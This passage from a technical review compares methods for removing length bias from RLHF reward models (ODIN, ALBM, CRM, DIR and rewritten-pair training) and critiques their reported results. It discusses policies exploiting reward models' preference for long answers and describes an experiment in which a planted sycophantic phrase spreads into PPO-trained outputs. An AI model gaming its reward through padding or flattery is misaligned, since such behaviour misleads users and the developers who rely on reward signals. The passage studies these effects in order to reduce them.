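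Fein and colleagues wanted length to have no effect on the reward among equally correct answers. That target suits the garlic question but would be wrong for the sky question, because its three answers are all correct and still differ in quality.

ODIN's length term is computed over a whole batch, so the quality head can still reward length on some prompts if it penalises length on others. Suppose lengths vary equally on all prompts, and quality rises by 1 point per 100 words on the three quarters of prompts where users want detail and falls by 1 point per 100 words on the rest. The average slope is then 0.5. Lowering every slope by 0.5 satisfies the length term but leaves slopes of 0.5 and −1.5. Where users want detail, the head now favours it only half as strongly as it should, so a small advantage in some other feature can outweigh it.

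To treat the two questions differently, a reward model also has to take the prompt into account. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that ordinary reward models hardly use it. They trained six on OpenAssistant comparisons, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a different prompt chosen at random. The models still made the same choice in 85% to 92% of pairs, and their accuracy barely changed. The model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 57.9% accurate with the real prompts, 58.2% with empty ones and 56.3% with random ones. The longer answer had won 59.8% of these pairs, so the model did no better than always picking the longer answer.

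### A length reward that depends on the prompt

ALBM addresses this by keeping the length head and giving it a different weight for each prompt:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + p(x) · r_L(x, y).

The third head, p, sees only the prompt and predicts how much length should count. The training loss includes a Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward, ODIN's length and orthogonality terms, and a separate Bradley-Terry loss for each of the quality and length heads. Because of these separate losses, moving reward from one head to the other changes the training loss, whereas it would not change a loss computed only on their sum.

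However, the loss does not limit p. If raters favour length on every prompt, p can take the same positive value everywhere and restore the whole bias. If they favour padded answers mainly on open-ended questions, p can fit that pattern too.

ALBM was more accurate than ODIN and length balancing in all five of the team's tests, which covered three base models on WebGPT and two other datasets. It was more accurate than an ordinary reward model in only two of the five, on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B and on rm-static (65.1% against 63.4%). The ordinary model was more accurate on WebGPT with Llama-3-8B (64.5% against 63.3%) and Vicuna-13B (63.3% against 62.9%), and on a dataset of technical questions (60.7% against 59.1%).

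The team also tested directly whether ALBM adapts to the type of question. They took posts from four advice forums, lengthened the preferred reply and shortened the rejected one, and measured accuracy. Then they did the reverse. The gap between the two accuracies measures how much a model's choices depend on length. The gap was large on all four forums for the ordinary model and small for ODIN. ALBM's gap varied by forum, following the correlation between human ratings and length. This shows that ALBM adapts to what raters on each forum prefer, though the test covered only four forums and the raters' preference may itself include some bias.

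After PPO training, average output length was 261 with the ordinary reward model, 228 with ALBM, 206 with ODIN and 125 with length balancing, compared with 198 before training. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM policy beat the ordinary one on 37% of prompts and lost on 28%, while the ODIN policy won on 28% and lost on 31%. All the rates reported for the two groups of prompts are multiples of 2%, which suggests only 50 prompts per group. With 100 prompts in total, the standard error of wins minus losses would be about 8 points, so neither result is clear. The judge's usual preference for longer answers may also have helped ALBM relative to ODIN.

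### One penalised head or two

A simpler design would keep ODIN's penalty and drop the length head. A single score r would then have the loss

ranking loss + λ · |corr(r, n)|,

where n is again the number of tokens.

Under simple assumptions, this gives the same ranking as ODIN. Suppose the network represents only quality q and length l, each with variance 1, and the two have a correlation of ρ. A score with exactly zero correlation with length must then be a multiple of

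q − ρ · l.

The single head and ODIN's quality head must both take this form. With several measures of quality, the two designs could weight them differently, except under a squared-error loss, where the weights are the same by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result about regression.

The length head can help when the penalty is soft, as it is in practice. Using length to predict preferences lowers the ranking loss, so a single head can reach a lower total loss by keeping some dependence on length despite the penalty. In ODIN, the length head can supply that part of the prediction, so using length in the quality head as well lowers the loss by less.

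*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* contains the closest direct test of the split. The linear version of its method, FiMi-RM, in effect penalises a single score for its correlation with length. Its win rate was within half a point of ODIN's on the same data and base model. The training schedules differed, but there is no sign that ODIN's second head helped.

Length balancing also uses a single head. In five tests by Bu and colleagues, it was more accurate than ODIN in three and less accurate in two, never by much more than a point. After PPO, however, it did worse than ODIN. The policy trained with length balancing won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%, perhaps because its answers were so short. *A Long Way to Go* also found that length bias remained after balancing on one of its datasets, RLCD.

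### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise a single head more strictly. Their causal reward model, CRM, sorts answers into groups by length and adds to the Bradley-Terry loss

λ · sum over pairs of groups of MMD(scores in one group, scores in the other).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two distributions. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only when they are identical, so it detects differences in the spread of the scores as well as in their average. CRM has an unconditional version, which compares all answers together, and a conditional version, which compares preferred and rejected answers separately, as ODIN's length term does.

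A score that would stay the same if only an answer's length changed requires identical distributions, but the paper acknowledges that identical distributions don't guarantee such a score. Like ODIN's correlation, the penalty can miss a preference for longer answers to the same prompt if differences between prompts cancel it out.

For length, the team trained Llama-3-8B on Alpaca comparisons and ran PPO with many settings. Both versions of CRM gave a better trade-off than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The team also used each reward model to rank 50 answers to the same prompt, and stronger regularisation moved shorter answers up the ranking. The ranking test is useful because differences between prompts cannot affect it. Neither test included ODIN, so they do not show whether CRM's single head would match two heads on the same data.

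An advantage of a single penalised head is that developers can apply it to features other than length. In the sycophancy test, the team added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, for 92.7% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. Unconditional CRM reduced that share to 62.6%, and conditional CRM reduced it to 19.8%.

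On film reviews that mentioned the spurious concept, the conditional version averaged only 58% accuracy, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for unconditional CRM. The best form of the penalty therefore varied with the task, and developers would need to test for the bias in question to choose between the conditional and unconditional versions.

### Hiding length from the representation

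Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, introduce DIR, which also has one score head. A small classifier looks at Δ, the winner's internal representation minus the loser's, and predicts whether the winner was the longer answer. At each step, the team first update the classifier, then train the reward model on

Bradley-Terry loss + λ · [ average of log q(bᵢ | Δᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Δᵢ) ].

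Here q is the probability the classifier assigns to a length label, bᵢ is the true label of pair i, and j runs over all pairs in the batch. The bracket measures how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own label than labels drawn at random from the batch. If Δ contains no information about length, the bracket is zero.

DIR compares two answers to the same prompt, so an amount that all the prompt's answers share cancels out. This avoids the weakness in ODIN's length term that lets differences between prompts hide a preference. If DIR succeeded completely, the model would be equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. That doesn't force it to choose the longer answer half the time. If raters chose the longer answer in 59% of pairs and the model agreed with them on 80% of each group, it would pick the longer answer in

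0.59 × 0.8 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 55% of pairs.

In practice the removal was far from complete. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This overall correlation includes differences between prompts, which DIR does not remove, so the correlation within pairs may have fallen more.

Li and colleagues compared DIR on length with ALBM, which has ODIN's two heads, but not with ODIN itself or CRM. They trained the DIR and ALBM reward models on 80,000 comparisons, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, and then used PPO to train two different policies against each.

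| Starting policy | Reward model | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ALBM | 63.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DIR | 66.2% | 19.7% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama-3-8B-SFT | ALBM | 57.7% | 5.1% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama-3-8B-SFT | DIR | 59.3% | 5.5% |

DIR was ahead on all nine benchmarks with the first policy and on six with the second. A good result therefore doesn't require a second head, but the comparison doesn't isolate the second head's effect, because DIR also measures length within pairs, can detect nonlinear relations, and acts on the representation instead of the score.

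Detecting nonlinear relations probably matters less for features that are either present or absent. When the team planted a preference for bold text and lists in the training data, an ordinary reward model scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of cases and the list version higher in 92.5%. A method that penalises linear correlation lowered these rates to 50.5% and 53.0%, and DIR lowered them to 51.2% and 52.0%.

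Stronger debiasing had a drawback, as on WebGPT. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it on the easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. The team suggest that simple cues are often enough to judge the easy pairs, so removing those cues lowers accuracy. The overall score rose by less than a point.

### Changing the comparisons

Cai and colleagues keep a single head and change what it compares. They hold the answer fixed and vary the prompt. Suppose the preferred answer has 150 words. They add "100 words or less" to the prompt, which the answer now violates, and train the model to score the answer higher under the original prompt. If the rejected answer has 80 words, it meets the same limit, and the model learns to score it higher with the limit than without. The loss is the average of

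−log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x with a limit the winner breaks, winner) )

and, with an adjustable weight, of

−log σ( r(x with a limit the loser meets, loser) − r(x, loser) ).

Each comparison scores the same answer under two requests, so a reward for length alone changes both scores equally and leaves the loss the same. The model can lower the loss only by relating the answer's length to the request. Length is therefore useful information for this model, while ODIN's quality head has to avoid it.

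To test quality separately from length, the team had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, keeping the meaning but making the winner longer in one version and the loser longer in the other. This is a better design than sorting pairs by the winner's length, because it compares the same content with the lengths reversed. Most of the ordinary reward models scored no higher than 60% on this test. In a poster at ICLR 2026, Cai and colleagues report that their reward model outperformed ODIN across model families and sizes, but the poster gives no figures.

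In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) also rewrote answers. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant, one with the same content at a different length and one with different content at about the same length.

Suppose a reference reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but switches to B when A is cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues infer that length drove the original choice, and train the new model to prefer B to the shortened A. For 47% of pairs, they found such reversals in more than half of the pair's variants. The new label comes from the reference model, not a person, and the shortening may have removed something useful. They also train the model to prefer an original answer to a degraded one of similar length, where the correct choice is much clearer.

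They rebuilt ODIN on the same base model, OpenLLaMA-3B, and trained policies against each reward model. The shorter-winner test uses only pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer. The win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Shorter-winner accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
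| Ordinary | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Rewritten pairs, from OpenLLaMA | 48.6% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |
| Rewritten pairs, from the ordinary reward model | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The policy results appear to decisively favor training with rewritten pairs over ODIN. ODIN's policy scored below the starting policy's length-controlled win rate of 17.0%, while the policies trained with rewritten pairs did far better with responses of almost the same length as ODIN's.

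The source of the policy gains is unclear, because neither reward-model test shows that any of these models measures quality well. On RewardBench, every model's average accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the shorter-winner test, a model could score 100% by always choosing the shorter answer.

ODIN and the new reward models share a base model, but they may also have been trained on different data. The team trained the new models on about 412,000 rewritten pairs, and the paper's main text does not specify which preference pairs it used for ODIN. The 25-point gap in length-controlled win rate could therefore come from the extra data as much as from ODIN's design.
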